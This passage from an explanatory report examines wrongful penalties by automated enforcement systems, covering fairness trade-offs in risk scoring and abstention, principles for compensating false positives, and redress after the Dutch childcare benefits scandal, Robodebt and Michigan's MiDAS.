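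Dallas probably does have more real violations in the south. The University of North Texas reported that the number of census tracts with the worst blight fell from 51 in 2011 to 31 in 2021, and that most were in southern neighbourhoods. According to TechSpot's *Dallas garbage trucks are using AI cameras to flag code violations* (2026), the city says the supplier trained the models on examples from different neighbourhoods and building styles to reduce bias. Neither fact measures the false positive rate, and measuring it would take random checks in each area.

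The cameras may have made exposure more equal, since checks no longer depend on neighbours' complaints. But accurate, evenly applied enforcement can still fall mainly on the poor if the rule covers things that cost money to repair. *New investigation finds Dallas AI code enforcement cameras may target low-income neighborhoods* (Corning, 2026) reported that the citations disproportionately affected homeowners who may not be able to afford the work. According to Gizmodo's *Big Brother on Wheels*, council member Chad West called the programme potentially "a tax on the poor". Better detection would not address that objection, but a repair grant or a longer deadline might.

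### When abstention widens a gap

Letting software abstain on uncertain cases can harm the groups it handles poorly, even when the aim is to protect them. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2021), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, tested abstention on five collections of images and texts. Average accuracy improved, but the gaps between groups often grew, and for some groups the software's remaining decisions became less accurate.

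Unequal error happens when the software is confidently wrong about a group, usually because it has learned a misleading shortcut. Suppose a pool detector relies on the colour blue and examines 1,000 homes with ordinary roofs and 200 with blue roofs.

| | Ordinary roofs | Blue roofs |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, if it decides every home | 100 of 1,000 (10%) | 110 of 200 (55%) |
| Homes decided, if it abstains when unsure | 840 | 90 |
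| Wrong among those decided | 40 (4.8%) | 60 (67%) |

The supplier could report that abstention cut the overall error rate from 17.5% to 10.8%, even though the error rate rose from 55% to 67% among the blue-roofed homes the system still decided. The system would make wrong decisions about 60 blue-roofed homes instead of 110, so abstention still helps their owners if the reviewers do their job. But the system would send 55% of blue-roofed homes to a reviewer and only 16% of the others.

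Jones and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions about how confidence is distributed, abstention improves accuracy for a group if the software is right about it more than half the time, and reduces it otherwise. When they trained models to be about equally accurate for every group before abstaining, abstention helped all the groups. Later work looked for a weaker condition. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2021), in *Fair Selective Classification via Sufficiency*, required that once the system's score is known, a person's group should give no further information about the true answer, which is close to equal calibration. Shah, Bu and colleagues (2022), in *Selective Regression Under Fairness Criteria*, found the same problem in systems that predict an amount, such as a person's income, and proposed similar remedies.

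An authority can test for the problem by reporting error rates and abstention rates separately for each group at every threshold it might use, if it has enough verified cases from the small group.

### The same mistake costs some people more

Even when error rates are identical, a wrong flag does more damage to somebody with no savings or adviser. About two-thirds of Earned Income Tax Credit audits in 2014 took place before the IRS paid the refund, which it usually holds until the audit ends. The average credit was $2,122. A household that borrowed that amount for six months on a credit card at 25% interest would pay about $265, while one that drew on savings earning 4% would lose about $42 in interest.

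The IRS conducts nearly all these audits by post and generally disallows the claim if the taxpayer doesn't reply in time. Poorer households may have more trouble understanding the letter, finding documents or getting expert help. Elzayn and colleagues noted that failing to reply is more common among Black taxpayers and doesn't necessarily mean the claim was wrong. Unequal audit rates can therefore lead to a larger inequality in wrongful penalties, and unequal access to appeals can widen it further.

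The cost formula can account for this. If a missed violation costs 100, and a mistaken suspension costs 100 to a household with savings and 400 to one without, the thresholds for suspension are 50% and 80%. Using the average cost of 250 for everyone would give a threshold of 71%, which is too low for the poorer household. Separate thresholds would be awkward because the authority would have to ask about savings and knowingly let more violations pass among people who had none. It could avoid this difficulty by continuing payments during the check, which would reduce the harm most for the people with the least.

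### Equal errors, equal risk or equal chances

People who agree on all these facts still disagree about what an authority should equalise. Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nathan Srebro proposed in 2016 that a system's error rates should be the same in every group. The argument for doing this in enforcement is that an honest person in group B has done nothing to deserve nearly five times the risk of an investigation. She faces that risk because others in her group make more incorrect claims, which she can't change by filling in her own form correctly.

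Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel defended the rival view, that an authority should estimate each person's risk as accurately as it can and apply the same threshold to everyone. Under this rule, two people with the same evidence against them get the same treatment. Equalizing error rates usually requires treating them differently because of their group, which may be illegal. An authority like the IRS also doesn't know which group a person belongs to.

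But equal calibration alone is too weak a test, as Corbett-Davies and Goel also argued. In the two-group example, an office could ignore individual evidence and score every claim in group A at 15% and every claim in group B at 30%. Those scores would be perfectly calibrated, but with a threshold of 25%, the office would investigate everyone in group B, including 700 people whose claims were correct, and nobody in group A. Risk estimates also depend on what the authority decides to look for. The IRS defined risk as overclaimed credits, and a different definition would have sent auditors mainly to other people.

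The legal scholar Bernard Harcourt argued in *Against Prediction* (2007) for checking people at random, partly because concentrating checks on a high-risk group can increase offending overall. If members of group B can't easily change their behaviour and members of group A can, moving checks from A to B may encourage more new violations in A than it prevents in B.

Random selection gives everyone the same chance of being investigated, but it can leave honest people in both groups worse off. The office in the example investigated 500 of its 2,000 claims. If it chose 500 at random, it would find about 112 incorrect claims instead of 300, and investigate about 388 honest people instead of 200. An honest person's chance of being investigated would be 25% in both groups, up from 4.7% in group A and 22.9% in group B.

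A small share of random checks is easier to defend, because an authority needs some anyway to find the violations that its score misses. At the IRS, random audits made up only about 2% of the audits of 2014 returns.

Better evidence reduces the gap under any of these views. If staff checked payroll records before contacting anybody, and cleared 90% of the wrong flags in each group, the office would needlessly investigate 0.5% of honest claimants in group A and 2.3% in group B. The ratio between the groups would stay the same, but the extra risk to an honest person in group B would fall from 18 percentage points to 1.8.

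## Who should bear the cost of a false positive

With better evidence, an authority penalises fewer honest people, but it will always penalise some, and somebody has to bear the loss. Unless someone steps in, most of that loss stays with the person who was wrongly penalised.

| Cost of a wrongful penalty | Who bears it if nobody does anything |
|---|---|
| Money taken or withheld | The citizen |
| Time spent on letters, calls and hearings | The citizen, and the authority's staff in the cases that reach them |
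| Fees for advisers and interest on loans | The citizen |
| Rent and other debts | The citizen, then any landlord or lender she can't pay |
| Distress | The citizen and her family |
| Lost trust | The authority, and everyone who relies on it, if honest people stop applying or replying |

A refund does not cover the other losses a false positive causes. A family that gets six months of benefits back has still paid interest on whatever it borrowed to pay the rent.

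### Five arguments about who should pay

Most private lawsuits depend on fault. Applied to enforcement, the argument is:

1. Whoever harms another person through carelessness or wrongdoing should repair the harm.
2. A wrongful penalty happens because somebody was careless or broke the law.
3. Therefore that person or body should pay.

Premise 2 is the weak point, because careful people also make mistakes. American courts sometimes use a test from a 1947 opinion by Judge Learned Hand, under which it is careless to omit a precaution that costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent. By that test, HMRC was probably careless in 2025, when it suspended child benefit before checking payroll records. It later checked them and restored 22% of the payments. If a wrongful suspension does £100 of harm, checking first was worthwhile if it cost less than about £22 a family.

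Guido Calabresi, an American legal scholar and later a judge, argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law could ask who can prevent a loss most cheaply, whether or not they deserve blame:

1. The law should keep the combined cost of errors and of preventing them as low as possible.
2. People take worthwhile precautions if they would otherwise have to pay for the harm.
3. Therefore the loss should fall on whoever can avoid it most cheaply.

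French courts have a principle called equality before public burdens, which starts from who benefits:

1. Everyone benefits from enforcement.
2. Citizens should share the burdens of public policy equally.
3. A person who suffers a serious loss through enforcement, without having broken any rule, carries far more than an equal share.
4. Therefore the public should compensate that person through taxes.

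In the leading case, from 1923, a landowner named Couitéas had a court order to remove people occupying his land in Tunisia, but the government refused to send troops because it feared bloodshed. The Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, held that the refusal was lawful but that Couitéas should not bear the loss alone. A claimant must show that the loss is abnormally heavy and confined to a few people, so the principle would not cover someone who loses an afternoon dealing with a mistaken letter.

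A stricter view would make the state pay for every wrongful penalty, however small:

1. Citizens cannot opt out of enforcement.
2. Whoever imposes a risk on people who cannot refuse it should pay for the harm, however careful they were.
3. Therefore the state should compensate everyone it wrongly penalises.

In France, people held in prison before trial and then acquitted can generally claim full compensation without showing that a judge made a mistake.

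Finally, the law could leave the loss where it falls. The American jurist Oliver Wendell Holmes defended this as the general rule for accidents in *The Common Law* (1881). Adapted to enforcement, the argument is:

1. Everyone benefits from enforcement, and everyone runs some risk of a wrong accusation.
2. Moving a loss from one person to another is expensive and does not undo it.
3. Therefore a citizen who was wrongly penalised without anyone's fault should get her money back and nothing more.

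Leaving the loss with the person wrongly flagged, on the grounds that everyone runs some risk, is reasonable for small losses, where handling a claim could cost more than the claim is worth. That argument is much weaker for large losses because the risk isn't evenly spread. The IRS, for example, audited Black taxpayers at about three to five times the rate of others.

### Three errors, five answers

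The arguments give different results for three invented errors.

In the first case, a claimant writes on a form that she moved house on 03/04, meaning 3 April. The benefits office reads it as 4 March and reclaims a month of housing benefit. In the second, a supplier releases a faulty software update that classifies solar panels as roof extensions, and a city fines the owners. In the third, lightning damages an airline's computer, which records the passengers of a cancelled flight as having left the country, and the tax office stops their child benefit.

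| Principle | Ambiguous date | Faulty model | Cancelled flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | The claimant or the office, depending on the form | The supplier, and the city if it failed to check | Nobody, so the family bears the loss |
| Cheapest avoider | The office, by changing the form | Probably the supplier, by testing the update | The office, by asking before it stops payment |
| Equality before public burdens | The public, if the loss is heavy | The public, if the loss is heavy | The public, if the loss is heavy |
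| State pays regardless of fault | The office | The city | The office |
| Loss lies where it falls | The claimant | The owners | The family |

The office could prevent the ambiguous date more cheaply than the claimant could, even though it looks like her own mistake. Suppose 10,000 people fill in the form and 100 of them each lose 500 because of the date, for a total of 50,000. If every applicant spent five minutes checking for ambiguities, and that time was worth 2 to each of them, the checking would cost 20,000. The office could print the names of the months on the form for perhaps 5,000.

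The cancelled flight is the hardest case for the fault principle. Nobody could have predicted the lightning, but the office could have prevented most of the harm by sending a letter, which protects against every kind of mismatch, including unforeseen ones. If the office sent the letter and waited a month, but still stopped a family's payment because the letter was lost in the post, Calabresi's principle would give little guidance. The family would have to rely on one of the principles under which the public pays regardless of fault.

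The case for making the authority pay the citizen first is that she usually can't tell which error she has suffered, only that the money has gone. The authority can pay her promptly and argue afterwards with its supplier about whose fault it was, since it has the contract, the records and the lawyers to do so. It could still reduce the payment for somebody who ignored several clear requests. The authority would be liable to the citizen regardless of fault, and Calabresi's principle would apply to dividing the cost among the organisations responsible.

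### How compensation changes the threshold

Compensation also gives an agency a reason to be more careful. If a wrongful fine costs 900 and a missed violation costs 100, the agency should fine someone only when it is at least 90% sure they committed a violation. An agency that ignores citizens' losses would fine everyone.

If the agency must refund each wrongful fine that someone successfully contests and pay a further 900, its expected cost per wrongful fine is 900 multiplied by the share that people successfully contest.

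| Share of wrongful fines compensated | Agency's expected cost of each | Agency's cheapest threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0% |
| 4% | 36 | 26% |
| 48% | 432 | 81% |
| 100% | 900 | 90% |

The city in the earlier example cancelled 4% of wrong notices before it made appealing easier and 48% afterward, which match two of the table's rows. At 4%, the agency would still be willing to fine a person who was probably innocent, even if it fully compensated every successful appellant. At 48%, its threshold for issuing a fine is much closer to where it should be.

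The economists A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell argued in 1998 that damages should equal the harm divided by the chance that the wrongdoer is held liable. If each person wrongly lost 900 and 4% of them appealed successfully, each successful appellant would get 22,500. That would correct the agency's incentive, but it would overpay those few people and leave the other 96% with nothing. Reopening every case affected by the same error would also correct the incentive, and the money would go to the people who lost it.

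The calculation assumes that the agency also bears the cost of missing a violation. If it must pay 900 for each false positive but loses only 10 when it misses a violation, its threshold rises to about 99% and it will enforce almost nothing.

### Budgets, caution and missed violations

Compensation mostly moves an existing loss from the wrongly fined person to the agency, though handling claims adds a real cost and some officials will object that it drains money from public services. Suppose an agency fines 1,000 people, 95% of whom are guilty, and each violator pays 200. It collects 190,000 from the 950 violators and owes 900 to each of the 50 innocent people, a total of 45,000, which it can easily afford. If only half of those fined are guilty, it collects 100,000 and owes 450,000, and the compensation bill is a good reason to stop the programme.

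Having to pay is less certain to make a government careful. The legal scholar Daryl Levinson argued in *Making Government Pay* (2000) that governments respond to political incentives rather than financial ones, so Calabresi's second premise may not hold for them. Damages reduce a company's profit, but when a government pays, taxpayers bear the cost, and the officials responsible may have moved on. The effect on behaviour probably depends on whose budget the money comes from.

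Paying compensation from the enforcement budget can hurt other people. Suppose a building department spends 200,000 on compensation and therefore employs four fewer inspectors, each of whom would have found ten dangerous buildings a year. Forty dangerous buildings a year would then go undetected, leaving their tenants at risk. A government could reduce this danger by compensating citizens from general funds and charging the department a smaller fixed sum for each error, large enough to encourage it to prevent errors without using up its budget.

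The tenants also best illustrate the objection that compensating false positives ignores people harmed by missed violations. A tenant injured when an illegal floor collapses has lost more than most people who are wrongly fined. She can sue the owner who built the floor, while a wrongly fined person can claim only from the authority and perhaps its supplier. That difference disappears if the owner is bankrupt. The law can compensate both groups. In 2004, for example, the Conseil d'État held the French state liable for failing to protect workers from asbestos. Missed benefit fraud supports the objection less well, because its cost is spread over millions of taxpayers, while wrongly stopping a benefit can leave one family unable to pay its rent.

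### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch state helps parents pay for nurseries and childminders through a benefit that can cover up to 90% of the cost for low-income households. Parents pay the rest. The tax authority paid the benefit in advance and settled the exact amount later, so any parent could end up owing money for a year that was already over.

For years the authority read the law as all or nothing. If a parent could not show that she had paid her full contribution, or if a document was missing, the authority could reclaim the whole year's benefit. Suppose childcare cost €12,000, the benefit covered €10,000, and the parent paid €1,500 of her €2,000 share. She would owe €417 if the benefit were reduced in proportion to what had been paid, but €10,000, or 24 times as much, under the all-or-nothing reading. The Council of State, which is also the highest court for benefit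 disputes, upheld that reading until October 2019.

If officials decided that a parent had acted with intent or gross negligence, the authority also refused her a personal payment plan. A family that could have repaid €100 a month then had to repay the whole sum at once, or the authority would take it from wages and other benefits.

#### What the risk model did

From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a risk model to score applications, and staff checked the ones with the highest scores. The country's data protection authority ruled in 2020 that it was discriminatory to use whether an applicant was Dutch as a risk indicator. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that officials who checked high-scoring files were not told why the scores were high. Gilman cites a finding that people of foreign descent were 3.52 times as likely to be identified for fraud.

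Parents came under suspicion through an anti-fraud team as well as through the model. The team investigated whole childminding agencies and, in the best-known case, stopped the benefits of some 300 parents who used the same one. By the end of 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights had decided 31 individual complaints of discrimination. It found indirect racial discrimination in 27 and direct discrimination in one.

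The model largely affected who was checked, while the all-or-nothing reading of the law determined how much a check could cost them. Without the model, the authority would have spread its demands differently, but a small gap in the paperwork would still have cost a family €10,000. With a proportional rule, a biased model would still have been unjust, but a typical demand would have been a few hundred euros. Both the model and the legal rule needed correcting, and the rule probably caused more of the total harm.

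A parliamentary inquiry reported in December 2020 that parents had suffered "unprecedented injustice", and the government resigned the following month. Gilman writes that up to 30,000 parents were accused and more than 1,600 children went into foster care. The foster care figure includes removals in affected families whether or not the scandal caused them. In 2022, Statistics Netherlands compared affected families with similar ones and found no sign that the scandal had increased removals on average, which doesn't rule out an effect in particular families. The government had promised to review all the removal files, but in September 2026 EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026) reported that the review would not go ahead for the time being.

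#### Compensation

The government promised every recognised victim at least €30,000. *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (Palmen, 2026), a progress report to parliament by the responsible state secretary, sets out the formula. For material damage, parents receive 25% of the amount they were deprived of. For distress, they receive €500 for each half-year the problem lasted. If the mother in the example lost €10,000 and the problem lasted eight years, she would get her €10,000 back, plus €2,500 and €8,000. That comes to €20,500, which is below the minimum, so she would receive €30,000.

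By the end of 2025, 69,577 people had applied and the government had recognised 43,753 of them as victims. They received about €40,400 on average. Children of victims can receive up to €10,000 each, and 115,368 children had been paid. Former partners can receive €10,000.

The ministry told MPs that the whole operation had cost about €6.9 billion by the end of 2025, of which only about €1.7 billion was basic compensation (Tweede Kamer, *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden*, 2026). Other money went on debts, family members, municipal help, further damages and a staff that peaked at more than 2,300 full-time posts. The ministry expected to need no more than €11.6 billion in total, or about €265,000 per recognised parent. The money comes from general government funds, so the tax authority's own budget bears little of the cost, which is the situation Levinson described.

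#### Errors in the compensation scheme

The compensation scheme also had to detect who was a victim, and it seems to have made both kinds of error. A quick first test rejected 14,805 parents whom the full assessment later recognised, about a third of all recognised victims. According to NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026), the newspaper NRC found that at least 20,000 recognised parents were not really victims. NRC relied on seven closely involved sources and on internal emails and memos.

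If NRC is right, at least 45% of the recognitions were mistaken. At €30,000 each, the mistaken recognitions cost at least €600 million, before counting debt relief and payments to children. Some of the parents recognised by mistake may also be among the 14,805, in which case the quick test classified them correctly.

A generous rule was still defensible. If refusing a real victim does €90,000 of further harm, the cost formula supports paying €30,000 to anyone with more than a 25% chance of being a victim. But the formula treats each applicant separately, and here the applicants shared a queue, so processing one claim could delay another. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) reported that senior officials and politicians ignored internal warnings, and that help for real victims was delayed as a result. The ministry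 is not reclaiming the money, and sending 20,000 new repayment demands would be hard after a scandal about such demands.

#### Delays and the state of the scheme in December 2026

By the end of 2025, courts had ordered the compensation office 17,937 times to decide by a set date. It had missed the date in 14,083 of those cases, or 79%, and 8,703 objections were still open.

Most of the remaining work concerns parents whose losses exceeded the basic compensation. By March 2026 almost 20,000 had applied for further damages and about 3,300 had received a settlement or decision. They can choose between MijnHerstel, the ministry's online service, and SGH, a foundation that listens to a parent's story and calculates a sum from it. Four in five choose SGH, although it takes about three times as long, according to Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026).

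In September, SGH was completing about 300 claims a month, but it needed to complete at least 675 a month to meet the government's target of the end of 2027. The higher rate would complete about 10,000 claims in the 15 months from October 2026, while the current rate would take until mid-2029 to complete the same number. Parents were waiting 180 days before SGH started on a claim, according to a parliamentary question by Moinat (2026), in *De opnieuw opgelopen vertraging bij de hersteloperatie toeslagen*. Palmen has set up a taskforce to speed up the process. A bill sent to parliament in October would clarify the steps and deadlines for municipalities and parents, according to Enneking (2026), in *Kabinet wil regels hersteloperatie toeslagenaffaire verduidelijken*.

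The route can make a large difference to how much parents receive. VVD members of the Tweede Kamer noted that further damages averaged €72,937 through SGH and €26,000 through the older official damages committee, and asked how the government could ensure equal treatment. The averages don't prove that similar parents received different amounts, because the two routes may have handled different kinds of cases.

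The burden of proof has also returned for some parents. The standard routes mostly presume that the scandal caused a parent's losses and pay fixed sums for them. The ministry told the Dutch parliament in February 2026 that a parent who wants an individual calculation must show that the link is plausible and cannot go back to the fixed sum afterwards. This is a sensible way to handle thousands of claims, but it makes the individual route risky for parents who lost their papers along with their homes.

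Such a link can be proved. Hart van Nederland's *Doorbraak voor toeslagenouders* (2026) reports that an independent examination found the scandal had caused psychological harm to two parents from Nijverdal and their children. Their lawyer said no civil case had established this before. A court had ruled in 2023 that the state acted unlawfully towards the family, but three years later they were still fighting for compensation for their actual losses.

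In an interim judgment on 25 November 2026, the district court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to the children of one victim, finding that it could have foreseen that years of repayment demands would harm them (van Arendonk, 2026, *Rechter oordeelt*). The judgment concerns one family (Blik op nieuws, *Staat ook aansprakelijk voor schade die kinderen van specifieke toeslagenouder hebben geleden*), and three MPs have put questions to the government about it (van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, 2026, *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*). If other courts follow, some of the 115,368 children may receive more than the payments of up to €10,000.

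### Redress in Australia and Michigan

Australia paid much less per person after Robodebt, the scheme that inferred benefit debts from averaged income. In a 2021 judgment, Justice Murphy put the unlawful debts at about A$1.76 billion, of which the government had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 people. EPIC reports US$525.5 million in refunds, roughly equal to that A$751 million, and adds US$1.25 billion for cancelled debts. The second figure is probably the total for all the debts, including the refunded ones.

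The refunds returned people's own money. The settlement Murphy approved added A$112 million, which would average about A$290 for each person who had paid, before legal costs. He thought the evidence did not show that officials had known the scheme was unlawful. The Royal Commission then published much more about what officials had been told, and the claimants' lawyers returned to court. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million, more than four times the original settlement. People's losses were the same as in 2021, but the evidence of fault had become much stronger.

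Michigan refunded $20.8 million to people whom its MiDAS software wrongly accused of fraud, and dropped criminal charges against 186 people. It had reversed about 44,000 fraud findings, so the refunds averaged about $470 per finding, although some of the accused had never paid anything. Compensation beyond refunds depended on lawsuits. In 2022 the state's supreme court ruled that people could sue Michigan for damages for violating their rights under the state constitution. A $20 million class settlement followed in 2024, nine years after the state had turned off the automatic findings.

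| | Netherlands | Australia | Michigan |
|---|---|---|---|
| People or findings | 43,753 recognised parents | 381,000 people who had paid | About 44,000 reversed findings |
| Refunds | Included in the basic compensation | A$751 million | $20.8 million |
| Compensation | €1.7 billion basic, including refunds, plus further damages | A$112 million, then A$475 million | $20 million |
| What prompted it | A parliamentary inquiry | A court case, a class action and a public inquiry | A mass review and a class action |

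The Dutch scheme pays far more because it has a high minimum and tries to repair the consequences of the demands, including debts and distress, but it is also far slower per person. Australia could refund people quickly from its own payment records, without asking them to prove how the demands had affected them. An authority can use both methods in turn, first automatically refunding everyone its records show it wronged and adding a modest fixed sum, then considering individual claims from people who lost much more.

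### Suing the vendor

Taxpayers paid nearly all of these sums. The Dutch and Australian governments largely built their systems themselves, but Michigan had bought MiDAS, and the claimants in *Cahoo* sued three of the companies involved as well as state officials. In 2024 one company settled for $120,000 and another for $60,000, together less than 0.4% of the $47 million that MiDAS cost.

Suing a vendor is difficult partly because the accused person has no contract with it. Constitutional due process binds the government, so claimants also have to argue that the vendor was in effect acting for the state. But the small settlement may be less unfair than it looks. Michigan's agency chose the rules that treated silence as fraud, went ahead against the advice of its own policy lawyer and laid off most of its fraud investigators, so the fault principle puts most of the blame on the agency. It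 was probably also the cheapest avoider, since it could have asked employers for weekly wages before accusing anyone.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive will help only some victims. It treats software as a product, so people can claim against its maker for a defect without proving carelessness. It applies to products sold from 9 December 2026 and covers injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost data, but not a purely financial loss such as a wrongful fine. A family like the one in Nijverdal might have a claim if faulty commercial software had caused the family's illness.

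An authority can also use its contract to give a supplier a financial reason to reduce errors. Suppose a supplier's model causes 40 wrongful fines a year, each doing 900 of harm, or 36,000 in total. Better testing would cost 10,000 and halve the number of wrongful fines. If the supplier bears none of the harm, it has no financial reason to test. If the contract makes it reimburse the authority for compensation caused by its errors, it will spend 10,000 on testing to save 18,000. It will probably raise its price by about 28,000 to cover the testing and the remaining compensation, but that is less than the 36,000 the authority would otherwise bear.

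A young supplier may not be able to pay if a single bad update leads to thousands of wrongful fines, so the authority should require it to carry insurance. The authority should also remain directly liable to the citizen, because someone behind on her rent can't wait for the authority to settle a dispute with its supplier.
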